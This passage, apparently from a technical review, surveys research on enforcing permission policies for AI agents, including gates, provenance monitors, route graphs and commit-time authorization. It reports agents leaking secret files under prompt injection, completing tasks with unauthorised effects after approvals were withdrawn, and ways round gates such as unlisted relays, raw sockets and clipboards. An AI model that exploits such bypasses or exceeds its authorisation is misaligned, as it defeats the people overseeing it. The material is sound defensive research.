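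The intent matters because the same function can be safe for one purpose and dangerous for another. If the user asks the agent to delete a specific file, the request must name the file, and the file must not be critical to the system. If the user asks it to clean up temporary files, each file it deletes must be in a temporary folder and old enough.

A policy is a list of rules, and each rule compares one fact about the situation with a condition. These facts, called contexts, come from the user's request, the system, the function's arguments and the agent's earlier actions. The agent may run function *f* under intent *i* only if

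every rule in *P*(*f*, *i*) holds for the current contexts

Harmless functions, such as reading the system time, need no policy. Dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always need the user's confirmation.

Command-line programs and APIs usually come with documentation from which a model can write policies. Graphical programs rarely do, so CSAgent works from their source code:

1. A language model finds the handlers for buttons and other controls, and records which control each one belongs to.
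2. A program-analysis tool traces the other functions that each handler calls.
3. A language model writes policies from this information, and developers can review them.
4. When the agent wants to click, CSAgent reads the structure of the current screen, finds the control at those coordinates and looks up the matching function.

Gong and colleagues implemented the method for Android apps. It found 1.93 times as many interface elements as a tool that explores programs by operating them, and 4.12 times as many as a tool that uses only program analysis. But it needs the source code, which a company often doesn't have for commercial software.

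At run time, the agent framework requests permission from a CSAgent service in the operating system before each function. To save time, another model extracts the intent from the user's request once, while the agent is planning. If a check fails, the service can prompt the user or send the agent the condition it didn't meet.

Other systems have a model write the policy during the task. Gong and colleagues had a model write policies for the same functions several times, and the average similarity between them was only 0.76 out of 1, even with the model's randomness set to zero. Writing policies in advance lets developers use a slower, stronger model and gives every user the same rules.

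The researchers tested CSAgent on three benchmarks, one for each kind of interface.

| Benchmark | Interface | Attacks that succeeded with CSAgent | Attacks that succeeded with policies written during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | Commands | 0.11% | 1.00% |
| AgentDojo | API calls | 1.97% | 4.82% |
| AndroidWorld | Screen | 1.21% | 5.09% |

Gong and colleagues report that, on average, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36 percent of attacks, added 6.83 percent latency and reduced utility by 9.33 percent. The first figure is a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the best result. An ordinary mean would be 98.9 percent. The other two averages combine very different benchmark results. Speed and utility fell by less than 5 percent on AgentBench and AndroidWorld, but CSAgent added 48.46 percent to the running time on AgentDojo.

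Under attack, the share of AgentDojo tasks that the agent completed fell from 53.75 to 35.48 percent. Many of these tasks rely on email or web pages, which the researchers marked as untrusted. They also ended a task at the first failed check, whereas in practice a user could approve the action and let the agent continue.

For commands and screens, the researchers simulated attacks by pairing a user's request with an action that didn't match it. This tests whether the policies detect a mismatch, but not whether an attacker could find a harmful action the policies would allow.

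Each benchmark used only one channel, so no agent could switch to another after a refusal. CSAgent organises its policies by application and function. The "Send" button in a mail window and a command that sends mail are different functions, so their policies may differ unless somebody keeps them consistent. A company could avoid inconsistent policies by mapping both functions to Zhu and Wang's "send" operation.

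CSAgent also depends on every action reaching it. Gong and colleagues trust the agent framework to request each check, and for their tests they added these requests to the frameworks. If the sales agent starts a script that contacts the mail server, the script won't request a check. CSAgent can decide which actions to allow, but another mechanism has to guarantee that every action is sent to it.

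### AIRGuard

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an action by the capability it uses, its target, its expected effect and the source that most directly led the agent to propose it. Zhu and Wang's ten fields don't include this source, which matters when a stranger's email supplies the recipient. AIRGuard lets untrusted content inform the agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an effect. Identifying the source may be difficult because a model's output can depend on everything it has read.

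AIRGuard's decision point has seven possible answers: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk and can give a stricter answer if the estimate is high, but a low estimate can't permit an action that nobody authorised.

Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, which contains 91 attacks through files and add-ons that the agent uses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate from 36.3 to 5.5 percent, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 88 to 84 percent. That share fell further on DTAP-150, a set of tasks with tool servers, where Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 94 percent of harmless tasks without AIRGuard and 76 percent with it.

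The AIRGuard paper compares enforcing the policy with only putting it in the model's instructions. On DTAP-150 with GPT-5.4-mini, the instructions alone reduced attack success from 22 to 17 percent, while enforcement reduced it to 4 percent. But AIRGuard has to intercept each action before it runs, so, like CSAgent, it misses effects hidden inside a tool server and code that runs outside the guard.

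### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden one

Even a perfect translation of each action can miss a leak. Suppose the sales agent opens the customer list on the screen for the weekly report and later replies to a partner through the mail API, both of which it is allowed to do. If the agent copies the customers' names into the message text, the API call has no attachment, and a normaliser that considers only this call may describe it as an ordinary reply.

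Zhu and Wang use labelled handles to catch one form of this problem:

1. The agent reads the list through any channel. The system returns a handle to the content and labels it confidential.
2. The agent asks to send a message that uses the handle.
3. The normaliser records the handle as an input to the message.
4. The decision point examines the full history together with the proposed message. An outside recipient would receive confidential content, so it adds a second effect, "data.disclose".
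5. The agent may send the message only if it has permission for both the sending and the disclosure.

The rule gives the same result whichever channels the agent uses for the two steps. In Zhu and Wang's scenarios, a shared policy without such a rule missed all 100 combinations of this kind. But as in Liu's tests, handles don't help if the model has already read the names and retypes them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, track where files come from. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and then asks to send the report. Both the tool and the recipient are acceptable, so the violation is apparent only from the file's history. Their monitor therefore applies the rule

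*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

where *z* is a new file, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the inputs from which the agent made it, and *L* is the set of a file's ancestors. The new file inherits every ancestor of every input, even if the agent copied only a harmless part. If the agent saves the customer list under another name, the copy is therefore still subject to the rule. When the record of a file's history is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of assuming that the file is safe.

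An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, caused forbidden effects in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the monitor and in 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 harmless tasks without the monitor and 100 with it. In separate tests, the monitor detected 86.2 percent of violations that depended on earlier steps. This fell to 60.0 percent without the links between files and to 20.0 percent without any memory of earlier events.

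When the researchers removed part of the event record, detection fell to 63.8 percent. An unguarded channel could weaken detection in the sales office in the same way. If the gates don't record that the agent read the list on the screen, a later message through a guarded channel may look harmless.

### Rules over the whole history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use a more general method. Their monitor, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results as events and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The policy is written in Datalog, a language that derives new facts from known facts and rules. One rule is

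Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*)

FORGE blocks action *a* if it sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it and sensitive data may have too. Two further rules define the last condition:

HasSecret(*e*) ← SensitiveInput(*e*)

HasSecret(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *d*) ∧ HasSecret(*d*)

An event has the label if it is sensitive input or depends on another event *d* that has the label. The Tainted label spreads the same way from untrusted input. Suppose the sales agent reads a stranger's email, opens the customer list and then writes a message to an outside address. The message depends on both the email and the list, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would also block a paraphrase or translation of the list, which the text matching in *Kairos* would miss.

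The same rule would let the message through if an employee asked for it and the agent had read nothing untrusted. To enforce its own policy, the company would have to drop the Tainted condition. But FORGE assumes that everything a model writes depends on its entire conversation history, so after reading the list, the agent couldn't send any outside mail in that session. The company could have the agent write the weekly report and answer customers in separate sessions, as long as the two share no memory.

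Palumbo and colleagues first tested FORGE with a GPT-4.1-mini agent that could read classified files and send mail. With only a warning in its instructions, the agent leaked a top-secret file in all five attacks. With FORGE it leaked nothing, and it still sent the harmless email every time.

They then compared several policies on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. All the agents in the table also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

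| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the permitted tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, no consequential action after untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks on each action's target and origin | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

FORGE enforced both policies in the last two rows, so the difference of about 29 percentage points in completed tasks comes from the rules alone. The more useful policy checks whether the user asked for the effect and where its target came from, but the agent still completes about a quarter fewer tasks with it than with no policy. Newer models would probably gain less security from these rules, but might still complete fewer tasks because of them.

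Enforcement can also help an agent that makes mistakes unintentionally. FORGE explains each refusal so that the agent can correct the action. With FORGE, task success on an airline customer service benchmark rose from 74.7 to 81.5 percent. Half of FORGE's decisions took less than a millisecond.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant action reaches the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded events are accurate and complete. FORGE connects to the tool dispatchers of several agent frameworks and to two common Python libraries for web requests. A program that opens its own network socket bypasses FORGE.

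### The clipboard and screenshots

Zhu and Wang say that their rule doesn't cover some ways of moving data, including the clipboard and screenshots. Computer-use agents routinely use both.

Suppose the agent copies the customer names in a spreadsheet and pastes them into webmail. The paste command is the same for a confidential list as for a greeting. To track the data, a gate would have to label the clipboard when the agent copies and treat its contents as an input when the agent pastes. It would also have to detect whether the employee or another program replaced the contents between the two steps. An operator could instead block copying between applications, but many office tasks depend on it.

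Screenshots are harder to control because the model can receive confidential data without opening a file. If the customer list is already on the screen when the harness takes a screenshot for another task, the model receives the names. A gate could label each screenshot according to the windows it shows. Under a rule like FORGE's, everything the model wrote after seeing a confidential window would count as sensitive. The harness could also hide confidential windows from the model, much as *Secure-CUA* hides untrusted parts of a page, but then the agent couldn't read the list from the screen for the weekly report.

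### Who writes the policy

The developer of a mail program knows what its functions do, the company knows which data is confidential, and the employee knows the purpose of the task. A good policy needs all three kinds of knowledge, but the company itself should write the rule about the customer list. In Anthropic's internal exercise, a plausible message persuaded an employee to give the agent harmful instructions. If employees could change the rule, a similar message might persuade one to change it.

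A language model can translate a company's written rules into code. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the model may omit a condition or invent one, so they check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the requirements. Gong and colleagues also record failed checks and users' decisions about them so that developers can improve the policies. After one round of revision, CSAgent blocked all the attacks in the command and screen tests. But these same attacks had revealed the gaps in the policies, so the result doesn't show how the revised policies would handle new ones.

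An approval is also weak evidence that a rule is too strict. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learned its policy from such approvals could permanently allow actions that an employee approved only because they were tired. The tool-policy system Progent avoids part of this risk. According to *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), it can narrow a policy automatically but needs separate approval to widen one.

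Users could instead set general rules before the agent starts. Yan tested this with 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, and a second had a model review them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

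The group that set rules in advance blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than the group that was asked to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked. The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but people didn't answer the remaining prompts any better. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish what caused the gap.

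### When asking the user helps

Many users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files.

More prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that, because human attention is limited, the safest policy prompts users about fewer actions than it could. But users who approve automatically may still pay attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

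The prompt's content makes a large difference. Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20, gave each group a different prompt, and asked each volunteer to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
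| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the small difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They would probably do worse in an office, where unsafe requests are rare and approval easily becomes routine.

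Asking is most useful when the employee has information that the decision point lacks and the authority to decide. The sales office shouldn't ask an employee whether the customer list may go to an outsider, because the company has already forbidden it. It could ask when the normaliser has translated the action completely but the monitor can't determine whether an attachment came from the list. The prompt should then state the attachment's known history, what is missing from that history and who would receive the file. Zhou and Zhang also suggest letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision, so the employee would have fewer prompts to read.

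## Showing that every route passes the gate and that approval fits the act

Even when an employee reads a prompt carefully and answers it correctly, the wrong message can go out. The agent may reach the mail server by a route without a gate, or the message may change between approval and sending.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* distinguishes the rule that a gate must receive a valid permission before it acts from the property that every path to the effect requires such a permission. A developer can build the rule into a gate and test it there. The property belongs to the deployment, so somebody has to examine the machine the agent runs on to establish it.

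### Working back from the sink

Zhu and Wang organise that examination so that a program can check the result. They start from the sinks, because many buttons, commands and tools may lead to the same mail server. For each kind of effect, the operator takes four steps:

1. Find the sink where the effect becomes lasting.
2. Work back from it to every entry through which the agent can request the effect, such as a button's handler, a command, an API endpoint, a script or a tool.
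3. Record each route with its entry, gate, normaliser and sink, and with the final check beside the sink.
4. Draw the components as a graph, with an arrow wherever one component can pass a request to another.

The graph must then satisfy this condition:

for every *r* ∈ *R* and every path *π* from *u*ᵣ to *d*ᵣ, *V*(*π*) ∩ *Cut* ≠ ∅

Here *R* is the set of listed routes, *u*ᵣ the entry of route *r* and *d*ᵣ its sink. *V*(*π*) is the set of components on the path *π*, and *Cut* is the set of gates. In words, for every listed route, every path from its entry to its sink passes through at least one gate. A program can test this by deleting the gates from the graph and searching for a path that still connects an entry to its sink.

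Suppose the sales office lists four entries: the mail window (W), webmail (B), the mail API (A) and a mail command (C). Each leads through a gate (G) to the mail server (M). The graph also contains a relay (R) that forwards the office scanner's documents straight to M. The mail command can use the relay too, but nobody has recorded this, so the graph has no arrow from C to R.

| Entry | Listed path | Path left on the list without G | Path left on the real machine without G |
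|---|---|---|---|
| W | W → G → M | None | None |
| B | B → G → M | None | None |
| A | A → G → M | None | None |
| C | C → G → M | None | C → R → M |

The graph passes the test even though the agent can send mail through the relay without going through the gate. If someone adds the missing arrow, the same test detects the bypass. The test can therefore prove that a list is consistent, but it can't detect what the list omits. The first of Zhu and Wang's nine assumptions is that the list matches the real machine exactly.

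### Prepare and commit

A request that meets a gate can still change after the gate has approved it. Zhu and Wang therefore check each request twice. In the first step, "prepare", the broker looks up the route, translates the request into the ten-field description of its effect and applies the policy. It then reads the current state of the object concerned and issues a ticket, which records:

- who is acting, and for which task and request
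- the route and the sink
- the effect and the permission that covers it
- the version of the route list and its gates
- the object's current state, including its version number and what its name refers to
- the effects that have already taken place

For several of these, the ticket holds a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The broker keeps its own copy of the ticket, so the agent can't alter or forge a ticket.

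The second step, "commit", happens beside the sink. The final check translates the action again, compares everything with the ticket and confirms that the permission is still valid. If somebody has edited the draft since the first step, its version number no longer matches and the check blocks the send. If the check passes, the system uses up the ticket and performs the effect in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of the same request could both pass the check before either used up the ticket.

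The sink then returns a receipt that identifies the ticket, the effect, and the state before and after it. A company can't easily add such a step to a mail service that somebody else runs, so it would depend on what the provider supports.

### A request that moves from a window to a command

Suppose an employee asks the sales agent to send a customer an order confirmation, which the policy allows.

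1. The agent prepares the message in the mail window, and the broker issues a ticket for the window route.
2. The window stops responding. The agent switches to the mail command and presents the same ticket.
3. The final check finds that the route differs. It refuses the request and cancels the ticket, and no message leaves.
4. The agent prepares the message again, this time for the command. The normaliser fills in the command's defaults, and the broker reads the current state. The effect is the same, so the policy gives the same answer, and the broker issues a second ticket.
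5. The final check accepts the second ticket, the mail server sends the message and the agent receives a receipt.

The policy's answer depends only on the effect, so it is the same for both routes. The routes must not share a ticket, though, because each has its own translation code, defaults and final check. The command might, for example, copy every message to a shared mailbox, and the first ticket covers the request only as the window would have carried it out.

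Both tickets also contain a key made from the task and request numbers, and the sink accepts each key only once. If the window had sent the message after all, the final check would reject the second ticket. As with SoundGate's keys, this works only if the retry keeps the same numbers.

### Why a lost receipt means "unknown"

Zhu and Wang allow three results. "Commit" requires a matching receipt, and "deny" means that a check failed before the sink acted. If the sink may have acted but no valid receipt has arrived, the result is "indeterminate".

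A network fault just after the mail server accepts a message would produce the third result. If the harness reported a refusal instead, the agent might send the message again. In *UndoBench* (2026), a simple retry after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the effect in all 400 runs on workflows that had no protection against duplicates.

Checking for the effect may not settle the question either. *RetryBench* (2026) points out that a call that timed out may have failed, may still be running, or may have finished without its effect being visible yet. An empty "Sent" folder could mean any of the three.

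A key that blocks duplicates makes a retry safe but doesn't show what happened the first time. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested this with lost and delayed responses. With duplicate protection alone, no effect happened twice in 100 trials on Linux, but all 100 outcomes stayed ambiguous. When the system also reconciled its records after a crash, no outcome stayed ambiguous. The sales agent's harness should therefore look up the original request number in the mail service before retrying.

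Zhu and Wang also keep an effect in the history when its receipt is lost. Otherwise an agent could read the customer list, lose the receipt and then send a message as if it had never read the list.

### What Zhu and Wang proved and tested

Zhu and Wang prove six theorems. If their assumptions hold, every effect at a protected sink comes from a listed route and matches its description. Two requests with the same effect get the same policy decision, and switching interfaces can't turn a forbidden effect into a permitted one or hide a combination that the policy covers. An effect takes place only in the state that the ticket records, and each reported success corresponds to one real effect. The last theorem combines these results for a whole session.

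They also show what goes wrong without each assumption. For example, if a normaliser drops the recipient, a message to a colleague and one to a stranger look identical, so permission for the first also covers the second.

The tests covered 12 kinds of effect, such as reading a document, sending a message and granting access. Each effect was available through five interfaces (window, command, API, script and tool server), which makes 60 routes. The 1,732 scenarios generated from these routes each ran in two runtimes, one that called the broker directly and one that passed requests through a queue.

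| Scenario | Number | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effect | 480 | Commit |
| Forbidden effect | 480 | Refuse |
| Forbidden effect tried through another interface | 384 | Refuse |
| Ticket presented on another route | 96 | Refuse, then commit with a new ticket |
| State changed after the ticket was issued | 96 | Refuse |
| Interface not on the list | 96 | Refuse |
| Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden disclosure | 100 | Refuse the last step |

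The full protocol gave the correct result in every scenario in both runtimes. Zhu and Wang then calculated how weaker controls would have done. A guard on one interface would have classified 576 scenarios correctly, or 33.3 percent. That figure overstates the guard's effectiveness, because 480 of the 576 were permitted effects, which it got right by not interfering. It would have stopped only 96 of the 1,156 scenarios that should have ended in a refusal.

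A policy shared by all interfaces classified 1,440 scenarios correctly, or 83.1 percent. The 292 it missed were the 96 route switches, the 96 state changes and the 100 combinations. It judged each effect correctly but missed these scenarios because it did not tie tickets to routes, recheck the state or track earlier steps. The route switches are the least serious of these errors, since the effect itself was permitted and the mistake was accepting the wrong ticket. In the other 196 scenarios, the policy allowed something it should have refused.

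These percentages depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang chose to generate, so they don't estimate how much protection a company would gain. The cases are synthetic, and the tests used no language model or real desktop application, so the perfect score mainly shows that the program follows their specification. Zhu and Wang also keep the code, scenarios and results private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

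The tests with deliberate faults are somewhat more informative. Zhu and Wang damaged the route list in 24 ways, including with arrows that led around the gate, and their validator rejected all 24. The normalisers rejected 720 requests with a missing field or a wrong identity. The commit step produced the specified outcome in all 168 of its tests, which included expired permissions, repeated tickets and lost receipts.

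None of this tests whether a list matches a real machine. Even the 96 scenarios with an unlisted interface assume that the request reaches the broker, which can then refuse it.

### Keeping an approval intact between components

Zhu and Wang name *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) as the closest earlier work. It deals with a request that several components handle in turn. In its example, a policy gate approves a payment to a merchant's alias, then the next component looks up the alias and inserts the attacker's bank account. If the system issues its final permit after that step, the permit matches the attacker's account.

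A signature from the component would prove only who made the change. Zheng and Yang therefore require separate evidence for every change to a protected field. In this case, a trusted directory has to sign a statement that the alias belongs to that account. Just before the change takes effect, the sink also checks the caller, the exact action, the current policy and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission.

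The resulting guarantee is that every external effect has a verifiable chain of evidence back to an authorised request. Zheng and Yang prove this under seven conditions, including complete mediation. They also prove that a single reachable path around the sink's check breaks the guarantee for that kind of effect, however well the other paths work.

The researchers tested CONTINUITY against 2,560 synthetic attacks, covering 32 kinds of fault in four settings, such as payments and email. None caused harm, and CONTINUITY completed all 700 harmless tasks. The strongest incomplete design had a policy gate and a final permit but didn't verify the steps between them, and 65.6 percent of the attacks succeeded against it. When the researchers removed complete mediation from CONTINUITY, attacks succeeded in 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and setting.

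These tests didn't involve a language model either, but the code is public. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the evidence is true. If the directory entry for the alias is wrong, CONTINUITY will carry out the wrong payment even though the chain of evidence is complete.

### Approvals that no longer apply

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides better evidence that approvals fail to fit actions in real products. It collects 17 security advisories for faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because the dialog hid some of a command's arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such faults are in general.

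His remedy, commit-time authorization, requires the sink to find one complete and current justification for the exact effect. The word "one" matters. Suppose somebody approves a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second approval for version 8 is later withdrawn. A careless check might find that the first approval is still live, that the second names the current version, and accept the change. But no live approval covers it. The sink must therefore check

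∃*J* ∀*s* *OK*(*J*, *s*)

and not merely

∀*s* ∃*J* *OK*(*J*, *s*)

where *J* is a justification and *s* is one of the things it must establish. The first formula requires one justification that passes every test, while the second would accept a different justification for each test. Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of his model in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

He also tested whether models notice such changes. In 36 trials per model, somebody withdrew an approval or changed a relevant fact during the task without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol finished the task with an unauthorised effect in 25 trials and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agent was notified of the change, this happened in 1 and 0 trials. The models mostly complied with changes they knew about, so the remaining problem is a change that happens after their last check.

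A better model can't always solve that problem. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve an action before it runs. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the state changed after the model had requested the action but before the approver accepted it. LangChain carried out all 28 writes without checking again, and the model had no turn in which to object. With commit-time authorization, the system refused all 28.

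The extra check usually took less than a millisecond, but strict version numbers can force agents that share an object to repeat work. When 16 workers tried to change the same object at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again because the first change had made their approvals obsolete.

When approvals and objects belong to different services, the approval service issues a short-lived reservation, and withdrawing the approval doesn't stop an action that already has one. A company can shorten the reservation, but slow requests may then expire before they reach the sink.

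Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY's unmodified code on his own cases. CONTINUITY refused withdrawn approvals, but it carried out a change that had been approved when the ticket was at version 7, even though the ticket had since reached version 8. It leaves comparing versions to the application. The three designs protect against different failures.

| | Zhu and Wang | Zheng and Yang | Santos-Grueiro |
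|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Each effect comes from a listed route and matches a current ticket for it | Each effect has verifiable evidence back to an authorised request | One complete, current justification covers each effect |
| Object changes after approval | Refused | Allowed, unless the application checks the version | Refused, if the policy requires the approved version |
| A gate on every route | Checked on the declared graph | Assumed | Assumed |
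| Evidence | Private code, synthetic cases | Public code, synthetic cases | Computer-checked proofs, real advisories, tests with models and agent frameworks |

For the sales office, I would treat these designs as complementary, because the route graph addresses unguarded paths and the other two address approvals that no longer fit the act.

### Scripts that change behind the same command

Free-form scripts are hard for all three designs. For example, the command "npm run build" runs whatever build script a software project defines. If somebody changes that script to also download a file, the command's text stays the same.

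Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, compared 111 approval records with what happened when the approved commands ran. Forty records omitted at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. General knowledge about each command would have reduced that number to 17, and information about the particular project to 13. They also prove that if two runs look identical to the policy but need different decisions, no policy can be guaranteed to get both right.

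A system can inspect the scripts and predict their effects before it asks for approval. On 17 test workflows, this reduced undisclosed effects from 10 to 3. But the policy asked for another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and in 9 of the cases that ran, the workflow had only the kinds of effect already evident from the command. A stricter rule for when to ask would have prompted in only 7 cases, but missed 2 of the 7 in which the command alone did not reveal an effect. Given how people respond to frequent prompts, a company may prefer to pin the script's contents by digest and ask again only when they change.

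### Keeping the route list current

A route list describes the machine as it was when somebody made the list. Zhu and Wang require a new version whenever a handler, command, script, tool, normaliser, gate or sink changes. The new version invalidates every outstanding ticket, but somebody still has to notice that something has changed.

Tool servers show how difficult that can be. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public registry of MCP servers. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed the description, packages or network addresses they advertise. In 40.6 percent, a description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, and many servers in the registry have few users. But the registry doesn't record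 versions of the tools themselves, so a tool's effects could change without the registry showing it.

Checking the version number isn't enough either. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to a set of tools and found seven whose responses had changed, although every server reported the same version as before.

An operator therefore needs several tests, because each detects a different kind of change.

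| What has changed | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A listed route has lost its gate | Delete the gates from the graph and search for remaining paths | Routes that aren't on the graph |
| New code calls a sink directly | Scan the code for calls to known functions with effects | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code inside other companies' libraries |
| The agent has gained another way to reach a sink | Try to use the sink directly with the agent's real credentials | Routes that nobody tries |
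| A tool server has moved or behaves differently | Compare its host and package digest with saved values, and repeat harmless test calls | Changes that the test calls don't trigger |
| An effect has already bypassed the gate | Match every entry in the sink's log with a ticket | Sinks whose logs the company can't read |

*Stop Means Stop* describes the limits of code scanning. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes the direct test and also recommends stopping the gate and confirming that no other program can still carry out the protected operation. In the sales office, a tester would stop the gate and try to mail a harmless file by every known route. If the file arrives, that route has no working gate. A gate that only records what it would have refused can reveal missing routes but can't show that it would have prevented anything.

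The tests should cover each kind of sink. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists such checks. For files, direct file functions and helper programs must either fail or pass through the gate. For network services, a different client program must need the same permission as the usual one. Zheng and Yang likewise advise testing whether the agent can reach an effect, not only whether each registered tool has a check. Such a test would have exposed the relay in the sales office, which was not on any tool list.

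The log comparison is the only test in the table that can reveal a route nobody thought of, but only after a message has left. Credential brokering can block many such routes, since the mail server then accepts only the broker. In the example, the relay has its own permission to use the mail server, so the company would also have to restrict who may use the relay.
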